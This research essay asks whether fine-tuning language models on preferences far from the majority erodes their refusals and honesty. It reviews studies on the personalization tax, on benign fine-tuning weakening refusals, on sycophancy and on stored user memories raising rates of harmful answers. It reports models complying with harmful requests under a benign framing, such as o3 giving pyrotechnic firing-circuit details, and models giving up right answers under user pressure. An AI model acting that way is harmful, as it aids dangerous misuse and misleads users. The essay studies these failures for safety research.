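# Does distance from consensus preferences predict the erosion of safety behaviour in fine-tuned models?

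## Preference fine-tuning and distance from consensus

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers to shape how it behaves. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Like other fine-tuning, it continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers usually pool the choices of many people, so the model learns the preferences most of them share.

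Training on pooled preferences serves some users badly, so researchers have begun to fine-tune models on the choices of one person or group instead. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that this can reduce a model's safety and reasoning ability, a loss it calls the personalization tax. The paper flagged users far from the majority as needing particular care. This suggests a general rule that the further a person's preferences lie from the consensus, the more training on them damages the model. Testing the rule requires precise definitions of "safety" and "distance".

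### How a model learns to refuse and to answer honestly

A model fresh from pre-training has no particular habit of answering questions, let alone of declining them. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may carry on with a list of similar questions, an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on the subject. Supervised fine-tuning changes this. The developer collects prompts, attaches a good answer to each, and trains the model to imitate the answers. The loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is

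$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the target answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token (a word or a piece of one), and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the target answers.

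The developer adds refusals to the dataset $D$ by mixing toxic prompts in with the ordinary ones and giving each toxic prompt a refusal as its target. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the data was often sufficient to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

The large labs add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. One grader scores an answer's safety, $s$, between 0 and 1, another scores its helpfulness, $h$, and the reward is the product $h \cdot s$. An answer that gives away something dangerous has $s = 0$, so its reward is zero however useful it is, while a refusal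 that offers a harmless alternative can still get a fair amount of reward. OpenAI's earlier approach trained models to either comply or refuse, and small changes in wording could change which they did. The company's o3 model worked out a firing circuit for a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same figures when the wording was slightly blunter.

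Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught three open models to refuse by supervised fine-tuning, by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and by a preference method called ORPO. No method achieved all three of the properties they looked at, which were spreading refusals over many components, preserving general ability, and allowing refusals to be corrected by small edits. The training method, and not just the data, changed how the models computed a refusal. The same later training could therefore do different damage to models that learned to refuse in different ways.

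No training method for honest answering is as simple as the one in the refusal example. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it fine-tuned the model towards the values in a published constitution, which covers honesty among other things. Indirect evidence suggests that such choices affect honesty more than raw ability does. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to know more (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). They attributed high honesty scores mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning. If fine-tuning can make a model honest, further fine-tuning can presumably reverse some of that effect.

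### Learning from choices

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to write down. For those, developers collect preference pairs, each of which holds two answers to one prompt and a label for the one a person prefers. Write $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$, and the developer fits it under the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. On that model, the chance that a person chooses one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

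$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

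The same formula shows how pooling affects disagreement among annotators. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines a pool in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% want careful caveats. If the developer trains on everyone's labels, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_{\text{direct}} - r_{\text{caveats}}) = 0.6$. The reward for directness is then about 0.41 higher, a smaller gap than if the minority's labels were left out. If the developer instead takes a majority vote first, every label favours directness and the minority's preference is lost.

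Once a reward model exists, reinforcement learning can train the language model to write answers that score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For any answer $y$, let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. This difference measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began. The loss that Lambert gives for DPO is then

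$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The loss falls when the chosen answer has gained more probability than the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, which is how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's.

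Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a DPO pair leaves the text unchanged but reverses the direction in which the loss pushes the model. Two people with opposed tastes can therefore supply training sets that differ only in their labels, which lets researchers study distance from consensus on its own. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both can become less likely. Lambert notes that in practice they often do, the rejected one more so. Some researchers suspect that part of the lost probability goes to kinds of answer that appear in no pair. If so, a dataset about tone could alter a model's refusals without containing any refusals.

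### How later fine-tuning weakens refusals

When a company fine-tunes a safe model on maths problems, the supervised loss measures only errors on those problems and doesn't reward the model for keeping its refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines this kind of case, in which safety can collapse even though the new data contain neither harmful content nor refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, substantially weakened the safety of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

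The effect of benign fine-tuning on safety depends heavily on which examples are used. *DataShield* (2026) scored the examples in ordinary instruction datasets by how far each one shifts a model's internal state along a direction associated with compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples severely damaged safety, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones left models safer than before on several benchmarks. These effects don't involve unusual preferences, so if one person's data erode safety more than another's, and the two people labelled different prompts or different answers, the content of those examples could account for the whole difference.

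### Testing refusals, honesty and knowledge

A test of refusals sends the model a fixed list $H$ of harmful requests and counts the answers that a judge, often another language model, marks as unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* defines the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge marks the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}\big]$$

and computes it on a benchmark named HEx-PHI, where a well-trained model starts near zero. Taken alone, the number is easy to game, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A decent test therefore includes harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, set "How do I shoot someone?" beside "Where can I shoot a good photo?" and found that stock refusal phrases in the training data push models towards reacting to surface cues of this sort.

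Honesty is harder to test, because a false answer can come from a lie or from a mistake. Ren and colleagues separate the two by asking the model about the same fact in two ways. They first use a prompt that gives the model some reason to state a falsehood, and record its statement, $S$. They then ask neutrally, several times, and take a consistent answer as the model's belief, $B$. The model lies when $S \neq B$ and is inaccurate when $B$ differs from the truth, $T$. Among the ten leading models of early 2025 for which they list rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 27% of the examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%.

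The test does not count evasive answers as lies, so fine-tuning that made a model vaguer would raise its honesty score without making it more forthcoming. Measuring knowledge requires a separate test, either the comparison of $B$ with $T$ or an ordinary exam such as MMLU, which asks questions across many academic subjects.

Fine-tuning can worsen some of these outcomes while leaving others almost unchanged. The clearest case is in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who fine-tuned five models on real conversations after rewriting the model's replies in a warmer tone. Across four sets of factual questions, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals, and the gap grew to 11 points when the user voiced a false belief. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed about the same,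 apart from an 8.6-point fall on MMLU for the smallest model, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Someone who tested only refusals and exam knowledge would have concluded that little had changed. The pattern looks more like a readiness to agree than a loss of knowledge, but this is a guess because the main tests compared the models' answers with the truth, not with the models' own beliefs.

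Anthropic reports similarly mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models and was less honest under pressure. But it rarely refused harmless requests, and its net accuracy on closed-book factual questions was within the error bars of its predecessor's. Safety behaviour here therefore means refusing harmful requests and answering honestly, with separate scores for each and for knowledge.

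### Majority agreement

The consensus preference on a pair is the answer that most members of a stated pool of annotators prefer. It need not be the correct answer, or the safe one. A person's majority agreement is the share of pairs on which that person's choice matches the majority's. For person $u$ and $m$ pairs,

$$a_u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{choice of } u \text{ on pair } j = \text{majority choice on pair } j\big]$$

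Low agreement means a large distance from consensus, and preference data from a person or group with low agreement are idiosyncratic data. Here are five invented annotators choosing between answers A and B on six pairs:

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | A | A | B | A | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Ben | A | B | A | B | B | A | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Chloe | A | B | B | A | B | A | 5/6 = 0.83 |
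| Dev | A | A | A | A | B | B | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Emil | B | A | B | A | A | A | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| *Majority* | A | B | A | A | B | A | |

Emil matches the majority on only two of the six pairs, 4 and 6. This is weak evidence about Emil's preferences, because coin flips would match the majority on two or fewer of six pairs about a third of the time. Over thousands of pairs, matching only a third would almost certainly not be chance.

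Dong and colleagues calculated this quantity for three datasets used in personalization research. Below, a pair is contested if any user dissents and highly contested if at least 30% do.

| Dataset | Who the users are | Samples | Contested | Highly contested | Majority agreement | Label consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated personas with opposed tastes | 53,000 | 100% | 98% | 0.51–0.59 | Perfect |
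| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators comparing summaries | 179,000 | 49% | 27% | 0.81–0.87 | Unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8 existing reward models | 333,000 | 87% | 16% | 0.33–0.93 | Perfect |

The TL;DR annotators mostly like the same summaries, which leaves little distance to study. The other two rows need more care.

Agreement near 0.5 is ambiguous. An annotator who clicks at random will score about 0.5, but so will a careful one whose criterion is unrelated to the majority's, such as someone who always picks the shorter answer in a pool that always picks the friendlier one. There may also be hardly any majority to agree with, as in P-SOUPS, where the personas were assigned opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so their votes tend to split evenly. Even six people voting by coin toss would average about 0.66, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority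 (assuming ties are broken at random). Dong and colleagues suggest that conflict or noise explains the scores. Noise is unlikely, because reward models trained on a single persona's labels predicted that persona's choices about 80% of the time, against 49% for a model trained on everyone's labels.

User 8 in PersonalLLM scores 0.33 over thousands of pairs, which means taking the opposite side from the majority two times in three. A user who merely ignored what the majority cares about could not score that low over so many pairs. The opposition is also learnable, since a reward model trained on user 8 alone predicted 71% of that user's choices, while one trained on the pooled data predicted 35%. Three or more of the eight users dissent on just 16% of pairs, so most disagreement in PersonalLLM involves only one or two dissenters.

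### Who is in the pool

A person's distance from consensus depends on both their own choices and the pool they are compared with. Suppose Fay and Gus, who share Emil's taste exactly, replace Ana and Ben in the invented pool. Emil's agreement rises from 0.33 to 1.00 and Dev's falls from 0.67 to 0.33, even though neither changed their choices.

Real annotator pools are also skewed. Gârbacea points out that current preference datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people, and argues that disagreement among annotators often reflects real diversity rather than labelling error. Someone whose preferences are far from the consensus in these datasets might be close to the consensus of another group.

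The majority in PersonalLLM consists of reward models, whose preferences can differ from people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, studied five features of answers: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. These features correlated positively with a strong reward model's labels (0.36 on average) and slightly negatively with human labels (−0.12). User 8 opposes seven other reward models, but we don't know whether it also opposes most people.

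### A hypothesis that can fail

The hypothesis is that, with content, quantity and label consistency held equal, fine-tuning a model on labels that agree less often with the majority causes a larger safety loss. To test this, several people each label the same pairs of answers to one set of prompts. The experimenter then fine-tunes a separate copy of the same safe model on each person's labels, with identical settings, and measures safety before and after.

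The hypothesis that distance from consensus predicts safety loss fails if the loss is about the same at every level of agreement. It also fails if the loss peaks near 0.5 agreement and shrinks below that, as one might expect if inconsistent labels were causing the loss. The baseline has to be a model trained on the consensus labels, because fine-tuning on almost any data may reduce safety somewhat.

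The preference pairs should also exclude choices about safety. If one answer refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, a person who keeps disagreeing with the majority may simply be voting for compliance, and a model trained on those votes will refuse less because they reward compliance. The claim that distance from consensus predicts safety erosion is interesting only for preferences about things like length, tone or detail.

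Comparing the three datasets of Dong and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of distance from consensus, because the datasets also differ in prompts, size and probably consistency. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to the right design when they trained three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so the style mattered rather than fine-tuning itself. But warm and cold styles are not ranked by popularity, so the effect of distance remains unknown.

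### Three other distances

Distance from the majority compares one person's preferences with other people's. A preferred answer $y_c$ can also be far from the starting model, meaning that the model would rarely produce it and $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$ is large. Either distance can be large when the other is small. For example, a group of doctors might unanimously prefer a terse clinical style that the model almost never writes, and a lone dissenter might prefer the likelier of two answers that the model wrote itself.

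Distance in subject matter is also separate from distance from consensus. The school maths problems in GSM8K have right answers, so annotators would rarely disagree about them, and majority agreement should be close to 1. *RefusalGuard* reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K still weakened refusals. Distance from consensus is therefore not necessary for a safety loss, though it might make one worse.

Another quantity is how far the model moves during training, which KL divergence from the starting model can measure. This depends on the training settings as well as the data. The same pairs will usually move a model further with a higher learning rate, more passes over the data or a smaller $\beta$, so consensus data could easily move it further than idiosyncratic data if the settings are more aggressive.

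In practice, distance from the majority and distance from the starting model tend to be correlated. In PersonalLLM, the starting reward model of Dong and colleagues matched between 60% and 72% of the choices of users 1 to 7 before any personalization, but only 40% of user 8's. User 8 is the furthest from both the majority and the starting model, so a safety loss after training on that user's labels could come from either distance. Separating their effects would require preferences that are unpopular but probable under the starting model, or popular but improbable under it.

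## Safety losses after training on individual and group preferences

Dong and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the hypothesis. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on one user's labels at a time, and measured how well it could still tell safe answers from unsafe ones. This ability declined on two of their three datasets. When they trained the model on all users' labels together, it declined on all three, and by more. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance from the majority causes the decline.

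### The personalization tax in reward models

The researchers measured safety with RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better answer the higher score, so its accuracy over $N$ prompts is

$$\text{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{better}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{worse}})\big]$$

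and random scores would get about half of them right. The benchmark has separate sections for safety, reasoning, ordinary chat and harder chat. In the table, "fit to users" is the model's accuracy at predicting the users' own choices.

| Dataset | Labels used for training | Fit to users | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 0.51–0.65 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
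| TL;DR | One user's | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| TL;DR | Pooled | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| PersonalLLM | One user's | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| P-SOUPS | One user's | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Training on single users lowered safety accuracy by 4 points on PersonalLLM and 10 points on P-SOUPS, but did not lower it on TL;DR. On P-SOUPS, the personalized models misranked 18% of the safety pairs, more than double the starting model's 8%.

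That is still well below the safety loss of up to 20% that the paper's abstract attributes to personalization. The only 20-point drop from single-user training was in ordinary chat, not safety, on P-SOUPS. Safety did fall by 22 points on P-SOUPS in a model that served all the users and received a user's ID with each prompt. But that model predicted the users' choices no better than chance, so it is poor evidence of how much successful personalization reduces safety.

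The datasets roughly fit the hypothesis. Users agree with the majority least in P-SOUPS, where safety fell most, and consistently in TL;DR, where it didn't fall. But the datasets differ in other ways too. The TL;DR model learned next to nothing from its users, predicting 65% of their choices both before and after training, so it had little opportunity to lose safety behaviour. The amount learned can't be the whole explanation either, because single-user training improved the fit by 15 points on both PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, yet the safety loss was two and a half times as large on P-SOUPS as on PersonalLLM.

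Comparing users within one dataset would avoid most of these problems. PersonalLLM has a wide enough spread of users for this, but the published safety scores aren't broken down by user. If the 0.88 is a plain average over the eight users, it could mean that every user's model scored 0.88, which would count heavily against the hypothesis, or that seven models stayed at 0.92 and user 8's fell to 0.60, which would strongly support it.

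No real people labelled PersonalLLM or P-SOUPS, the two datasets that showed a loss, so neither contains the preferences of an actual person with unusual tastes. A reward model also only ranks answers, and its mistakes would reach the public only if a developer used it to train a chatbot. That chatbot would already refuse some requests, and training would usually penalise it for moving far from its starting point. These safeguards might reduce the damage, but training could also increase it by finding and exploiting prompts on which the reward model prefers the unsafe answer. RewardBench has no separate score for honesty or factual knowledge, so the experiment does not show whether either was affected.

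### Pooled labels did more damage

Pooled training lowered safety by 22 points on P-SOUPS, 9 on PersonalLLM and 5 on TL;DR. Single-user training lowered it by 10 points on P-SOUPS and 4 on PersonalLLM, and raised it by 1 on TL;DR. Pooled training was also worse for reasoning. Pooled labels are about as close to the consensus as training data can get, so if distance from consensus predicted safety losses, pooled training should have caused the smallest ones.

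On P-SOUPS, the personas' opposing preferences cancel out when pooled, so the model learned no preference, but its safety still fell by 22 points. Training on labels that contain no overall preference can apparently reduce safety substantially, so a safety loss doesn't prove that a model has absorbed one person's unusual preferences.

The PersonalLLM result is harder to dismiss, because that dataset does have a real majority. Training on pooled labels raised the fit to users from 0.62 to 0.73, but safety still fell about twice as far as it did with single users. Perhaps labels from several users pull the model in more directions than one user's consistent labels do. The pooled model may also have moved further from its starting point, but the published scores don't show whether it did. The explanation that seems to fit best is that fine-tuning this reward model on new preferences reduces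 safety somewhat, and that training on one consistent user reduces it less than training on several users.

### Training on demographic groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They compared models trained on women's ratings with models trained on men's, and did the same for liberals and conservatives and for White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings on each side.

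Models trained on different groups' ratings differed on the quality being rated, but not detectably on other qualities. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 0.046. The models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness were about equally toxic.

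In experiments by Ali and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on one quality considerably changed another, but by about the same amount whichever group supplied the ratings. Compared with untrained models, training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, against 0.083 for training on emotional awareness. Training on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.15, against 0.24 for training on toxicity. Their conclusion that group preferences enter a model without unintended shifts in other behaviour therefore goes too far, because comparing two groups cancels out any effect that both kinds of training share.

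This is mild evidence against the hypothesis, since the raters' identity made little difference outside the trained quality. It is only mild because nobody ranked the groups by distance from the majority, and because raters within each group often disagreed. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group. A bigger problem is that all seven models were "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions, whose makers had tried to remove their refusals, so the experiment can't show whether group preferences erode refusals.

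The same project also tested what happens when a developer discards disagreement. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned models on each version:

| Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Training on the versions of the data that kept dissent made the models safer than training on the versions built on consensus. The amount of data explains part of this, because raters disagreed about some 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was small. It doesn't explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both leave one label per answer. When a minority of raters find an answer toxic, their ratings seem to provide useful information that is kept in an average but lost in a majority vote. These raters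 were disagreeing about safety, so we can't infer from this result what happens when people disagree about length or tone.

### Opposite opinions on the same questions

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They turned American opinion surveys into preference pairs for 13 groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For each survey question, the preferred answer argues for the option that most members of the group chose, and the rejected answer argues for another. They then fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on each group's pairs.

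Within a category such as politics, every group had the same questions and the same number of preference pairs. The Democratic and Republican training sets were close to mirror images, with the preferred and rejected positions swapped. This design has most of what a fair test of the hypothesis needs, but it lacks a measure of each group's distance from the majority.

The outcome measured was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, which relates more to honesty than to refusals. In one test, the model answers a factual question and is then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The test measures how often the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. The questions don't mention any demographic group, so any difference between the models has to come from their training.

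The table shows the published scores after DPO, averaged over the four models. "Match" is the share of held-out survey questions on which a model favoured the group's most common answer.

| Group | Match before training | Match after training | Right answers swapped for wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.40 | 0.53 | 10% |
| Republicans | 0.35 | 0.42 | 13% |
| College graduates | 0.40 | 0.48 | 11% |
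| High school or less | 0.39 | 0.45 | 13% |
| High income | 0.40 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Low income | 0.40 | 0.49 | 13% |

Models trained on Republican opinions gave up right answers more often than models trained on Democratic ones. The order was the same in all four models, though Llama-3.1-8B accounts for most of the gap (25.3% against 18.5%). Zhao and colleagues tested whether such group differences could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels thousands of times. Three of their seven measures passed this test, including the rate of giving up right answers but not the accuracy lost when a user suggested a wrong answer.

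The match before training is a rough measure of each group's distance from the starting model. Republicans were the furthest away and their models gave in more, which would fit an explanation based on distance. But the groups defined by education and by income began almost equally far away, and some of them differed nearly as much in the outcome. Zhao and colleagues list both this distance and the amount of disagreement within each group among the properties they did not control. They suggest building artificial groups from randomly chosen respondents, so that researchers could vary these properties without changing the demographic label.

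The content of the opinions is a better candidate, at least for the social part of the study. There, the models responded to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Democratic opinions were about 0.3 points more validating on a five-point scale. In one post, a parent refused to let a 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. The most similar training question was about encouraging girls, which Democrats thought received too little emphasis and Republicans thought received about the right amount. The Republican-trained model took the parent's side, and the Democratic-trained model questioned the decision while calling the parent concerned and involved. This looks like an opinion carried over to a new case, and it would be odd to call it a loss of honesty. The researchers point out that the resemblance doesn't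 prove this question caused the reply.

Group training did not make models consistently worse either. Depending on the method and the measure, between 37% and 81% of the adapted models scored below their starting model on the factual sycophancy tests, where a lower score generally means less sycophancy. The choice of method also mattered at least as much as the choice of group. Averaged over all groups and models, misleading users lowered accuracy by 7.6 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 5.1 points after DPO, although both methods used the same pairs. Under DPO, this drop differed by 1.4 points between the Republican and Democratic groups. Each model had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

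### Harm from general-purpose preferences

If training on ordinary, pooled preferences also harms safety, then the unusualness of a set of preferences may not be the cause of a safety loss after training on them. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested the effect of training on pooled preferences, using about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters, first by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then by either reinforcement learning or DPO. They tested each model before training and after each stage.

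Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by an average of 25%. The models agreed with less than 40% of stereotyped statements about groups of people before training and more than 80% afterwards. They also leaked private information more often. Toxicity hardly changed, and the models got better at recognising immoral acts, failing to flag about 39% of them after training compared with 57% before.

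Most of the loss in truthfulness came from the supervised stage, which never uses the rejected answers, so the content of the preferred answers must matter a lot. Some of them are bad. In one example, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the preferred answer recommends malware, while the rejected one only asks how the user plans to do it. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples chosen for helpfulness teach a model to go along with whatever a user says, which would explain the stereotypes.

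These were small, older models with no prior safety training. The experiment therefore shows that preference data can make a model less truthful, but not that it can erode existing safety training. Still, the fall was large enough that a test without a consensus baseline could be badly misleading.

None of these four studies relates an individual's agreement with the majority to a fine-tuned model's refusals, honesty or knowledge. Dong and colleagues have the distances from consensus but publish no safety scores for individual users. Zhao and colleagues have comparable training sets but no distances, and Ali and colleagues used models that had little or no refusal behaviour left. The analysis behind the results on general-purpose preferences doesn't separate the dataset's annotators.

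### Personalization without training

Most people who use a personalized chatbot use the same model weights as everyone else. The system stores facts about the user and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. This can also weaken refusals. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* when they gave models harmless memories from long, ordinary conversations about things like hobbies, work and daily routines, and then asked harmful questions. They compared five memory systems, each of which supplied three memories per question, with a version of the same assistant that had no information about the user.

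| Model | Harmful answers without memory | Harmful answers with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The ranges cover the five memory systems. Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to what they call intent legitimation, in which a memory provides an innocent reason for the request and the model responds as if that reason were true. In their main example, a user who likes hiking asks for something dangerous, and the assistant treats the request as a question about campfires.

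To test this, the researchers added conversations about one theme at a time, such as loneliness, illness or money trouble. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the question. Otherwise they stayed about the same or decreased, so information about a user doesn't always make a model less safe. When the researchers reworded the harmful questions to suit each user's life, the increase was largest for Deborah, a bereaved user who relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for Evan, whose conversations were about everyday routines. Neither had obviously unpopular preferences. What they had told the assistant seems to have mattered more than how many people shared their tastes.

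The researchers found that adding memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal representation of harmful questions towards that of harmless ones. They reversed much of the safety loss by having the assistant, before answering, look for memories that might make a harmful request seem acceptable and add a reminder not to use them in that way. With one memory system, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6%, lower than its rate with no memory at all. The model evidently could still refuse harmful requests and only needed the right prompt to do so.

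Preferences in a prompt can also cause factual mistakes. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a relevant preference, such as a wish for short answers. They then looked only at the questions in $Q^*$, the set that a model had got right without the preference, and computed

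$$\text{Breakage rate} = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q^*|}\sum_{x \in Q^*} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the model is still right when the preference is in the prompt}\big]$$

The rate was 5% for GPT-4.1 and 26% for Mistral-7B. It somewhat overstates the harm, because it ignores questions that a model got right only with the preference. Still, the preferences were ordinary, and a request for brevity sometimes cut short the reasoning a question needed.

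Okite and colleagues reduced the problem by splitting the work into two calls to the model. The first answers the question without the preference in the prompt, and the second adapts the finished answer to the preference. For Mixtral-8x7B, this lowered the share of answers that were wrong or ignored the preference from 26.1% to 18.9%. In these cases the model could apparently already produce the right answer, but the preference interfered while it was working the answer out.

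A broader comparison of 13 models, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also reported a decline, with sycophancy worsening by an average of 61.7% when models had information about the user. Each model was tested with no such information, with a profile, with memories, and with both. A language model scored how far each answer had drifted towards the user's preferences compared with a generic answer, so the figure is less reliable than a count of factual errors.

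A gradient conflict arises when a training update that lowers one loss raises another. Putting a memory into a prompt involves no update, so gradient conflict can't explain why the model then answers a harmful question. It might still explain the loss of safety during fine-tuning, since the two failures can have different causes. But a fine-tuned model might also pick up a user's reasons and circumstances from the training data and treat them as grounds for complying, much as a model does when its prompt contains a memory.

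To separate these explanations, researchers could give one copy of a model a user's preferences in the prompt, fine-tune another copy on the same preferences, and compare the safety losses. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they gave models they had not fine-tuned a one-line description of each group. The description barely changed how well the models matched the group's opinions, but it shifted their sycophancy scores about as far as DPO did with 13,500 to 28,170 preference pairs per group. A comparison with more detailed prompts would show how much harm the preferences do without fine-tuning, and only the additional harm from fine-tuning would need an explanation in terms of gradients.

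## Conflict between preference gradients and safety gradients

Fine-tuning on a person's preferences changes parameters that the model also uses to refuse harmful requests, so the preference gradient may conflict with the safety gradient. *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes this conflict as the prevailing explanation for safety loss in fine-tuned models, but rejects it as the main cause. Conflict could explain an effect of distance from consensus only if gradients from dissenters' preferences oppose the safety gradient more than those from the majority's preferences do.

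### What one training step does to safety

Let $L_{\text{pref}}$ be the loss on a user's preference pairs and $L_{\text{safe}}$ the loss on a set of safety examples, such as refusals of harmful requests. Their gradients are $g_{\text{pref}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$. A training step of size $\eta$ on the preferences changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g_{\text{pref}}$. Over a short distance a loss is nearly a straight slope, so the step changes the safety loss by roughly the dot product of the safety gradient and the step:

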